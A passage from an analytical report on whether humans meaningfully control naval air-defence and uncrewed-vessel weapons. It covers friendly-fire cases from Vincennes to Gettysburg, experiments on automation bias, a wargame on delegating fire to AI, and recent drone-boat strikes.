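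Crowe's argument has some merit. Correct data would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner, and most of the F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas in the previous week had flown in the morning, when Flight 655 was the only scheduled civilian departure. But the captain of *Sides*, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged it harmless from its path, its lack of radar emissions and past experience. Two of his crew had identified it as an airliner. The comparison is imperfect because *Sides* was 18 miles away and was not fighting gunboats, but it shows that a crew with similar sensors could judge the aircraft correctly in time.

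Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct and judged that Rogers acted prudently given the information available. Crist had censured one officer, but the secretary of defense ordered the censure withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies a Commander Lustig as the officer faulted for not checking what he told the captain.

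Officials also repeated the crew's mistakes to the public as fact. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first account, that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor, with Fogarty's finding that it was slower, climbing and within the corridor. Without the tapes, the crew's version might have become the official one.

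### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its group in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking ships with drones and missiles. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of tankers to refuel the ships had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

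The crew had two systems for identifying friendly aircraft, and both had been failing for weeks. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers, and Link 16 is a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF faults included out-of-date returns and replies that the ship's systems did not match to tracks shared with other ships. The people on watch that night did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning.

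According to Air Force Times, the group launched strikes on Yemen at about 17:00 on 21 December, which *Gettysburg* had not helped to plan. Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised the captain of *Gettysburg*, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to voice concern.

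As the jets returned to the carrier, the crew's picture of the airspace got worse. A new watch was taking over in the combat information centre. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were still returning appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

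At 23:25 Greenwich time, which was already 22 December locally, *Gettysburg* fired an SM-2 missile at the first jet. The jet's two aircrew watched the launch and assumed the target was a drone, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers picked them up. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had called a cruise missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

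The cruiser fired at the second jet within about a minute of the first launch. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) adds that *Gettysburg* tracked a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

Officers elsewhere in the group could have forbidden the second shot, but under command by negation their silence let the captain's decision stand. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second launch. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The power to veto a shot is of little use when the officers who hold it are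 still working out what is happening or the crew doesn't hear them.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that Hodges had low awareness of the situation and that the crew could not help restore it. According to the Washington Times (2025), they cited "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. Hodges left the ship in January 2025 at the end of a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has not disclosed whether this was a punishment.

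Accounts of the equipment's role conflict. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, crew members who did not challenge the decision, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. But officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other Aegis ships, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies. The investigation counted the faulty equipment among the circumstances of the decision. The fault seems to have been a cause that a better-informed crew could have overcome.

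Both captains acted on false information, but investigators cleared Rogers and blamed Hodges, partly because they applied different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by what the crew had reported, whereas the *Gettysburg* investigators judged Hodges by "the totality of information available". Rogers might have failed the second standard too, since Aegis had the correct altitude throughout.

The Navy heavily redacted the *Gettysburg* report. The public accounts treat both shots as the captain's decision, but they don't describe the doctrine statements in force or give a button-by-button record like the one from *Vincennes*.

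### Phalanx and Patriot

In some Phalanx accidents, nobody chose the target at the moment of firing. During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on the American ship *El Paso* hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck the assault ship *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to divert an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit *Missouri*. The guns were evidently not programmed to account for friendly ships in the line of fire.

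A human decision caused the best-known Phalanx accident involving an aircraft. In June 1996 the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before the A-6 had left the area in which the gun could engage it.

Patriot, an American land-based air-defence missile system, relies more heavily on automatic classification. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile.

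A British board of inquiry found several causes. The classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which limited the crew's view of the wider air traffic. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. The crew formally approved the shot, but their decision depended mostly on the computer's label.

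On 2 April, Patriot operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later described Patriot's operating procedure in the war as largely automatic and recommended more operator involvement. A ship's weapon system in automatic mode could misclassify an aircraft in the same way.

### The school in Minab

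A strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli air campaign. AI's role in the strike remains unproven. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and Iranian authorities reported that more than a hundred people were killed, many of them children. According to press accounts, a preliminary American military inquiry attributed the strike to American forces and to outdated information that still listed the building as part of the base.

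American commanders have said that they used AI to sort information during the campaign and that humans made the decisions to fire. This does not show that AI selected, ranked or checked this target. Critics have alleged that it did, and members of Congress have asked the Pentagon, but no official finding that settles the matter appears to be public. An outdated record could have misled a planner who used no AI, or software could have carried the error into a target list faster than people could check it. To determine which happened, investigators would need the target's file, showing when somebody last reviewed the building, what the software did with the entry and who approved it.

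### The cases compared

| Case | System mode | Who could decide | Time available | Source of error | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | Phalanx in standby | Captain or tactical action officer | About an hour after first report of the jet | Crew did not ready the defences | Captain and watch officers at fault |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Human approval | Captain or tactical action officer | 3 min 40 s from the captain's first warning | False code and altitude reports | No culpable conduct |
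| *El Paso*, 1989 | Phalanx, apparently automatic | Crew, by veto | Seconds | Gun fired again at a falling drone | Rounds hit *Iwo Jima* |
| *Jarrett*, 1991 | Phalanx automatic | Crew, by veto | Seconds | Gun fired at chaff | Rounds hit *Missouri* |
| *Yūgiri*, 1996 | Phalanx, fired on order | Gunnery officer | No enemy, so no deadline | Order came too early | Officer at fault |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Automatic classification, crew launch | Battery crew | About a minute | Aircraft classified as a missile | Faults in criteria, training, transponder and communications |
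| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Largely automatic | Operators | Unclear | Aircraft taken for a missile | More operator control needed |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Captain's decision; Aegis settings not public | Captain; superiors by veto | Not public; about a minute between shots | Faulty identification, poor awareness | "Neither reasonable nor prudent" |
| Minab, 2026 | AI's part not established | Not public | Not public | Outdated data, by press accounts | No public final report |

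### Human error and machine error

The official view in 1988 was that people had failed and the equipment had worked. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, drawing on leaks of Fogarty's findings, reported that sailors under pressure had misread the radar data. The *Vincennes* tapes support this. A computer comparing successive altitudes would not have reported a descent. The *Stark* and *Yūgiri* cases also count against the idea that human authority is a safeguard in itself, since people with full control made the basic mistake both times.

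But an automatic *Vincennes* would still have needed a firing rule, and the result would have depended on it. The sample doctrine for the Ship Self-Defense System described earlier required a speed of at least 500 knots, so the ship would not have fired at an airliner flying at 380 knots, or at an attacker flying that slowly. If the rule had copied the captain's criteria, such as departure from Iran, a closing course and no answer to warnings, the ship would have fired on Flight 655 even without a false report.

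There is also good evidence that the design of the displays contributed. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but recommended that the large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that captains would not have to keep shifting their attention between screens.

On *Gettysburg* the technical fault was more direct, because the ship's systems did not show the crew that the jets were friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. This resembles what laboratory researchers have studied as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But the watch did not know the identification system was faulty, so better checking would have been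 difficult.

The two explanations are compatible, and we need both to explain most of these accidents. On *Vincennes*, the computer had correct data, but people distorted it, partly because the displays made it awkward to check. The *Gettysburg* crew trusted an incomplete picture, and the Patriot crew trusted a wrong label. Both cruiser captains had the authority to decide, but in practice their control depended on someone giving them correct information in time. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, but in the extra two minutes he heard more reports from the same people, who by then were convinced that they were watching an F-14.

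### Shots that nobody investigates

Accident reports cannot show which arrangement is safer, because they omit most of the decisions crews make. According to Fogarty, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio in the month before the *Vincennes* incident, and only two were commercial. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through a single control area in one week that July. Crews therefore left almost all airliners alone, and no inquiry examined those correct decisions.

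Chance can determine whether an error is recorded and whether it does harm. On 8 June 1988 the frigate *Halyburton* ordered a British Airways flight to turn away, and the turn brought it dangerously close to another airliner. The incident is on record because air traffic controllers in Dubai protested. In February 2024, Business Insider reports, a German warship mistakenly targeted an American drone over the Red Sea, but a radar malfunction kept its missiles from reaching the drone.

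The same problem affects judgements about automation. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks in 2003, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many sorties, even a very small rate of misidentification could cause a few deaths. Suppose that crews approving each shot made four wrong engagements in 2,000 encounters, and an automatic mode made one in 100. Crew approval would have caused more accidents but had a lower error rate, 0.2 per cent against 1 per cent. If the automatic mode had instead handled 5,000 encounters with the same single error, its rate would be 0.02 per cent, below the crews' rate.

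Even these rates would be misleading if crews used automatic mode mainly against fast missiles in open water and required human approval in crowded skies, where mistakes are easier to make. A fair comparison would need the number of encounters in each mode, the kinds of traffic around the ship, and the attacks that each mode failed to stop. Navies may hold some of these figures, but they do not publish them.

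## Experiments and wargames: whether human approval is a real check

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can record every decision and deliberately give people wrong advice to see how often they accept it. A person who must approve a machine's advice can fail through automation bias or its opposite, algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

### Retargeting Tomahawk missiles

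The Tactical Tomahawk is a version of the U.S. Navy's long-range land-attack missile that a controller can redirect in flight. While it was in development, the Navy expected one strike might involve up to 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, the controller would have to choose quickly which missile to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer's recommendation would help.

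The participants were 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia, who had about 90 minutes of training and passed a quiz that six others failed. They worked from a printed grid that listed missiles down the side and targets across the top. It showed the time left to decide on each possible diversion. Each student handled one scenario with recommendations and one without. The recommendations were circles, shaded to show how well each of three missiles suited the new target. For half the students, the recommended missile was the wrong choice because of intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

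Students decided faster with the recommendations but were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more errors when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2.4 per cent of the time). Some of those errors may have come from an extra piece of information that the students with the wrong recommendation also had to weigh. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not establish cause and effect.

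They still changed the design. In the next prototype, the software would find every missile that could reach the new target, which is tedious work with a clear answer, but the controller would choose among them without a ranking or recommendation.

In another missile-planning experiment, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues expected people under time pressure to rely more on automation. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* reports that participants did use it more often, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly.

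These tasks involved planning strikes on land targets. Good public experiments on air-defence teams are harder to find. After the *Vincennes* incident, the U.S. Navy funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, but it concentrated on displays and team training rather than on whether approval works better than a veto.

### Approval and veto with armed drones

The nearest test of a veto over weapons used simulated drones. In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, one person supervised four drones that were attacking enemy air defences on a tight schedule. There were four versions of the software:

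| Version | What the software did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as text | Operator |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | Operator |
| Active | Also flagged busy periods and recommended changes | Operator |
| Super-active | Drew the timeline and carried out the attacks | Software, unless the operator vetoed |

In the last version, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, and the operator could use it to stop the action. The twelve participants were students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel. Each had at least 90 minutes of training and then completed two half-hour sessions.

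Operators with the veto showed signs of automation bias, while those with the active version became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. But the experiment had only twelve people doing two sessions each, an average of six sessions per version. It also left out the most useful comparison, a version that proposed a shot and waited for approval.

Cummings and Mitchell also describe two earlier studies, by Ruff and colleagues, of people controlling up to four drones. Approval had significant advantages over manual control, but the results for the veto were mixed. In the first study, people performed best and understood the situation best under approval, but in the second there was no difference between approval and the veto. Together, these experiments slightly favour approval, but they are too small to be conclusive.

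Thirty seconds is also a long time by the standards of ship defence. In the earlier example of a fast sea-skimming missile, the crew had about seven seconds to decide. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats even ten seconds as a weak safeguard if operators are poorly trained.

### Advice about unidentified aircraft

Much larger experiments have tested how people respond to advice about whether an aircraft is friendly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary.

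After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as either extensively tested or still being tested. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

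People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it and recognise its limits as they learn more.

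Half the advice was right, so this curve measures reliance, not error. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer.

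The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures understate the problem, because the advice was right in many of the rounds counted. In a separate analysis of rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences such as practice scores and trust in AI, the rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. On both measures, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be led into an error.

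Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. This may be wrong, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, although the paper describes selecting cases where the two conflicted. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about 45 per cent of rounds, so there should be roughly 1,580 easier rounds with advice in total. The analysis covers 1,592. If it does include matching rounds, people who were right at first and kept their answer would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

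The paper's naval example of aversion is also doubtful. Aegis on the *Vincennes* had recorded the aircraft's true altitude and code but had not identified it as an airliner, yet the paper describes the crew as rejecting a correct identification.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. Responding to testing claims would be useful on a ship where those claims were true, but in the experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description.

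### Measuring the human's share

If an operator approves nearly everything a machine recommends, it is tempting to conclude that the machine is deciding. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, put a number on the human's part. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a choice whose options have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

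H = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

An evenly split choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If X is the human's action and Y is the machine's output, the human's responsibility is

H(X|Y) / H(X)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the human's action that remains once the machine's output is known. The fraction equals 1 if the action is independent of the output, and 0 if the output completely determines the action.

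Suppose a machine's advice is evenly split between "fire" and "hold", and the operator departs from it at random 5 per cent of the time. The operator's actions are then evenly split as well, so H(X) is 1. Once the advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 log<sub>2</sub> 0.05 − 0.95 log<sub>2</sub> 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. If the operator departs from the advice only 1 per cent of the time, the share falls to about 0.08.

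A low share doesn't show that the operator is careless. One operator might check every recommendation from a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time and correct all its mistakes. Another might work with a perfect machine and press the wrong button once in every hundred decisions. If their departures from the machine's recommendations were spread evenly between "fire" and "hold", both would have a share of 0.08, although the first operator prevents every error and the second causes them all. An operator who carefully checks a perfect machine and always agrees would score 0, the same as one who never looks at the screen.

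Douer and Meyer call this causal responsibility and distinguish it from moral and legal responsibility. It is an average over many decisions, so a rare veto that saves an airliner has little effect on it.

They tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was sound or defective, with help from a machine. The lengths of sound and defective items overlapped, and the researchers made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap. Every student used both a weak machine, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87 per cent correctly.

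| Student's own ability | Machine | Best share in theory | Average share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The weak students with the strong machine contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and their results were worse than if they had ignored the rectangle and followed the machine every time. A high human share therefore does not prove that the check is useful either. The students judged quite accurately how much they had contributed, which suggests that people can often tell when a machine is contributing more than they are.

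The best human share also depends on which mistakes the machine's designers most wanted to avoid. For a second experiment, with 30 students, Douer and Meyer set one strong machine to catch 99.6 per cent of defective items, which meant that it also flagged 65 per cent of sound ones. In their model, this change raises the best human share for a weak student from 0.12 to 0.73, even though the machine can tell the items apart just as well as before. By the same reasoning, a system tuned never to miss a missile will recommend firing at many harmless tracks, so its operator needs to be ready to refuse.

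### Rules for an AI-equipped carrier group

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used a wargame to study how people set the rules for automation in advance. The 214 participants came from military, government, intelligence and academic backgrounds. Working in 48 teams, they played senior American officials advising the president during a crisis with China.

An American carrier group was near the Taiwan Strait, where small Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to its ships and had shot at a helicopter. The group had a new AI system that linked all its defences, distinguished friend from foe and ranked targets. The system could fire by itself or leave the final decision to a human, and according to the briefing, automatic operation increased combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American personnel,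 protect the ships and avoid escalation.

The teams could recommend any combination of these orders:

- fire at nearby Chinese vessels with whatever weapon the commander thought appropriate
- hold fire unless fired upon
- hold fire without the president's approval
- let the AI choose targets and fire
- let the AI choose targets but have a human fire
- have a human choose targets and fire
- hold fire at all costs

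Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others read that it did so 95 to 99 per cent of the time. Some read that the crew had only basic training on the system, and others read that the crew had trained thoroughly under stress. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended.

The result for accuracy is surprising, since a system that is 70 per cent accurate makes 30 mistakes in 100 assessments and one that is 99 per cent accurate makes one. Perhaps the players gave more weight to the danger of war with China than to technical details. The game may also have been too small to detect an effect. With about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, a gap of less than roughly 28 percentage points in the popularity of an order could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

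The paper only partly shows how much the teams delegated, because it uses their choices mainly as a baseline for judging language models. The human teams were less inclined than two of the three models to let the AI choose targets while a human fired. That could mean they preferred full human control, full automation or neither. The study's aggressiveness score can't show which, because it counts all three arrangements as aggressive.

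In the second half of the game, the teams had to choose a national response after the system fired on militia boats and killed fishermen. The president had authorised the system regardless of what the teams advised. Nobody played the watch officer who might have stopped the shot, so the game is evidence about how officials set rules, but not about whether a crew can enforce them.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams of players. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the humans did, while the figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. OpenAI has since replaced these models several times, so the results describe older technology.

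### Training, displays and uncertainty

The cadets' results are encouraging for training, the most popular remedy, but Kahn and colleagues could not establish that training caused the difference because they didn't assign anyone to it. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52 per cent, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference. A proper test would train a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves.

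A short course might even do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with none. The survey compared different people rather than following anyone through a course, but its result is a reason to measure the effects of training before depending on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent design, especially for systems likely to be upgraded.

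Showing uncertainty might help too. In the drone experiment, operators could ask to attack a target later than planned. Permission was nearly certain if they asked 15 minutes ahead, but the chance fell to zero as the deadline approached. The screen did not show these odds, and operators tended to act as if they were always the same. Cummings and Mitchell did not test a display that showed them.

Designers can also show the facts and leave out the recommendation, as in the revised Tomahawk prototype. In a study cited by Cummings and Guerlain, Sarter and Schroeder examined how pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Accurate advice improved the pilots' performance, but those who received wrong advice did worse than those who had none. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that displays should present information without recommending an action unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Deciding without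 a recommendation takes longer, and a controller choosing between Tomahawks may have that time when a crew facing a supersonic missile may not.

Explanations are less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. That research favours designs that make people check the machine's output themselves.

Making the machine more accurate can weaken the human check, because people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The operator and machine together may still make fewer mistakes. Suppose a machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its operator accepts a fifth of the wrong advice, so 2 per cent of decisions are wrong. If a better machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the operator accepts four-fifths of the wrong advice, only 0.8 per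 cent of decisions are wrong.

### From students to a ship in combat

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. The cadets' results differed markedly from the public's on the same test, which counts against this argument. Cadets are also an imperfect substitute for naval watch officers, who have years of practice with their own equipment. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with enlisted leaders, other services and mid-career officers.

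The design of the aircraft test probably made people more resistant to bad advice than a crew would be. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer on a ship may see a recommendation before forming a view. The advice was also wrong half the time, and a crew whose system has been right for months has less reason to expect a mistake.

Other differences between the experiments and a real ship could make officers more or less likely to catch a machine's error. They can consult colleagues, who may notice the error or, as on *Vincennes*, reinforce it. Fear might make them more careful or less able to think, and an experiment with a $50 prize cannot reproduce it. The aircraft test measured only whether people accepted wrong advice. It did not measure how often they would overlook a threat because the machine had failed to raise an alarm, which is the error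 that would let a missile through.

A more convincing experiment would put trained watch teams in a ship simulator, randomly assign each team to a system that needs its approval to act or one that acts unless the team vetoes it, and make the machine's errors as rare as they are at sea. Rare errors would make the experiment slow and expensive. If one recommendation in 100 were wrong, a team would have to handle about 2,000 recommendations for researchers to see how it responded to 20 errors.

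## Trials and combat: who fires the weapons on uncrewed vessels

For a human to control the weapons on an uncrewed surface vessel, someone must either send the decision to fire over a data link or make it before the vessel leaves. According to Responsible Statecraft, designers have so far kept a human in the loop for the lethal functions of most autonomous vessels, with that person deciding remotely. This is hard to check for a particular vessel because "autonomous" can refer to steering, sensing, choosing the target or releasing the weapon, and officials have seldom explained who or what did each.

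### Missiles on uncrewed ships

In September 2021 the Pentagon released a short video of the uncrewed ship *Ranger* launching an SM-6, a missile for use against aircraft and ships. Janes believes the test took place in late 2020. *Ranger* is a 59-metre former supply vessel, and the missile came from a container on its deck that holds four, according to TWZ. The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel* (2021) describes the launcher rising and sending one missile into the air.

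Popular Science's *The US Navy launched a missile from a ghost ship. Wait, what?* adds that the launcher moved "at a remote signal". This suggests that a person elsewhere fired the missile, but the writer was describing the video and may have assumed the signal was remote. The Pentagon's caption doesn't mention who gave the order or whether the missile had a target. *Ranger*'s sister ship *Nomad* had completed a 4,421-nautical-mile voyage as an autonomous vessel by June 2021, according to IFLScience, so *Ranger* could probably steer itself, but it is unclear whether it did so during the launch.

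In an April 2021 test, by contrast, the crewed destroyer *John Finn* fired an SM-6 at a target far beyond the line of sight, using a track that crewed and uncrewed systems had built together, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Unmanned Battle Problem Missile Launch Integrates Manned and Unmanned Systems* (2021). An uncrewed vessel with no weapons can therefore affect what a crewed ship fires at.

At RIMPAC 2026, a multinational exercise near Hawaii, a sail-powered Saildrone Surveyor launched two JAGMs, missiles originally designed for aircraft to fire at ground targets. The craft sailed itself, but fire control ran through the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System (ARES), according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat* (2026). The word "remote" suggests that an operator elsewhere controlled the launch. The operator's identity isn't public, and neither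 is whether the same person chose the target.

Who controls the weapon could also depend on how the missile is guided. JAGM can home in on laser light reflected from the target, in which case whoever points the laser controls the aim point until impact. It can also use its own radar. Tom's Hardware doesn't specify which mode the Navy used. The Saildrone and an MH-60S helicopter also combined their sensors to detect and identify a stand-in for an enemy, but this may have been separate from the missile shots.

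Manufacturers promote this division of labour as an advantage. L3Harris (2023) describes its vessels as autonomous "at the platform level with remote control of high-end mission payloads". DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* describes a similar split on a Marine Corps boat that could steer itself or follow a pilot's commands. Its loitering munitions (small drones that circle before they attack) were launched at designated targets through a separate control interface. The Marine Corps later terminated the programme.

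Steering takes constant attention for days or weeks, so automating it saves most of the labour. A launch order takes only a few seconds of contact with the vessel and can't be undone, so it makes practical sense to leave it to a person.

On 14 October 2026 Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced that the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier group had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel, the first carrier group to do so. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026) reports that the Navy has disclosed neither the vessel nor its payload. Cao's remark, "Imagine having more guns out there", describes an ambition and doesn't establish that this vessel carries any. The vessel could plausibly be a Saildrone, since the same carrier group took part in the Saildrone firing, but that is only a guess.

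The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) describes plans to use large uncrewed vessels as extra magazines for crewed ships. The crewed ship would presumably choose the target and order the launch. But according to the same report, uncrewed vehicles in general can be operated remotely, semi-autonomously or autonomously, so the plan doesn't establish who would fire. The question will soon apply to many more ships. *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in September the Navy announced plans to order 30 medium uncrewed vessels, ten from each of three companies.

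### The strike on Bandar Abbas

On 12 July 2026, three Corsair boats exploded at the Bandar Abbas naval base in Iran. The Corsair, made by the Texas company Saronic, is 24 feet long and can carry 1,000 pounds at up to 35 knots. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, said the strike was the first time those forces had used sea drones in combat.

CENTCOM has not said who or what steered the boats or chose the aim point. The target is also slightly unclear, because CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) could refer to a facility that maintains submarines and ships, or to a submarine and a ship maintenance facility. Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026) describes the target as a docked midget submarine. The difference matters because a planner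 can enter a pier's coordinates days ahead, while software aiming at the submarine itself might have had to recognise it.

Press accounts differ on how the boats were controlled and who ran the operation. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) reports that the boats approached "under autonomous control", a detail that isn't in CENTCOM's statement. It also credits Task Force 59, the Navy's unit for uncrewed systems in the region. But a defence official told USNI News that CENTCOM ran the operation directly, according to The Aviationist (2026). Sandboxx (2026) writes that Corsairs can operate autonomously, in swarms or by remote control, with a human making some decisions, such as whether to use munitions, over a data link. This describes the boat's capabilities, and the strike may have used any of these arrangements.

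CENTCOM's video includes footage from a camera on one of the boats during its final approach. The boat blew up, so it almost certainly sent the footage over a data link first. An operator could therefore have been watching, and perhaps steering, until shortly before the explosion, though a boat can send pictures without receiving commands.

It is also plausible that the boats steered themselves. In one test, Corsairs made more than 30 autonomous harbour transits, although according to Marine Link, human operators worked continuously to keep the long-distance operations going. People almost certainly chose the base as a target, since the strike was part of a wider campaign. It has not been disclosed whether a person also picked the exact point of impact and, if so, whether they did so before departure or during the final run.

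Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, warned against drawing broad conclusions from the war's public examples. Military Times (2026) quotes Tallis calling them "an iterative learning moment, not a fully formed vision of the future fight". Tallis thinks uncrewed vessels are still especially suited to surveillance and that there isn't yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in their use for strikes.

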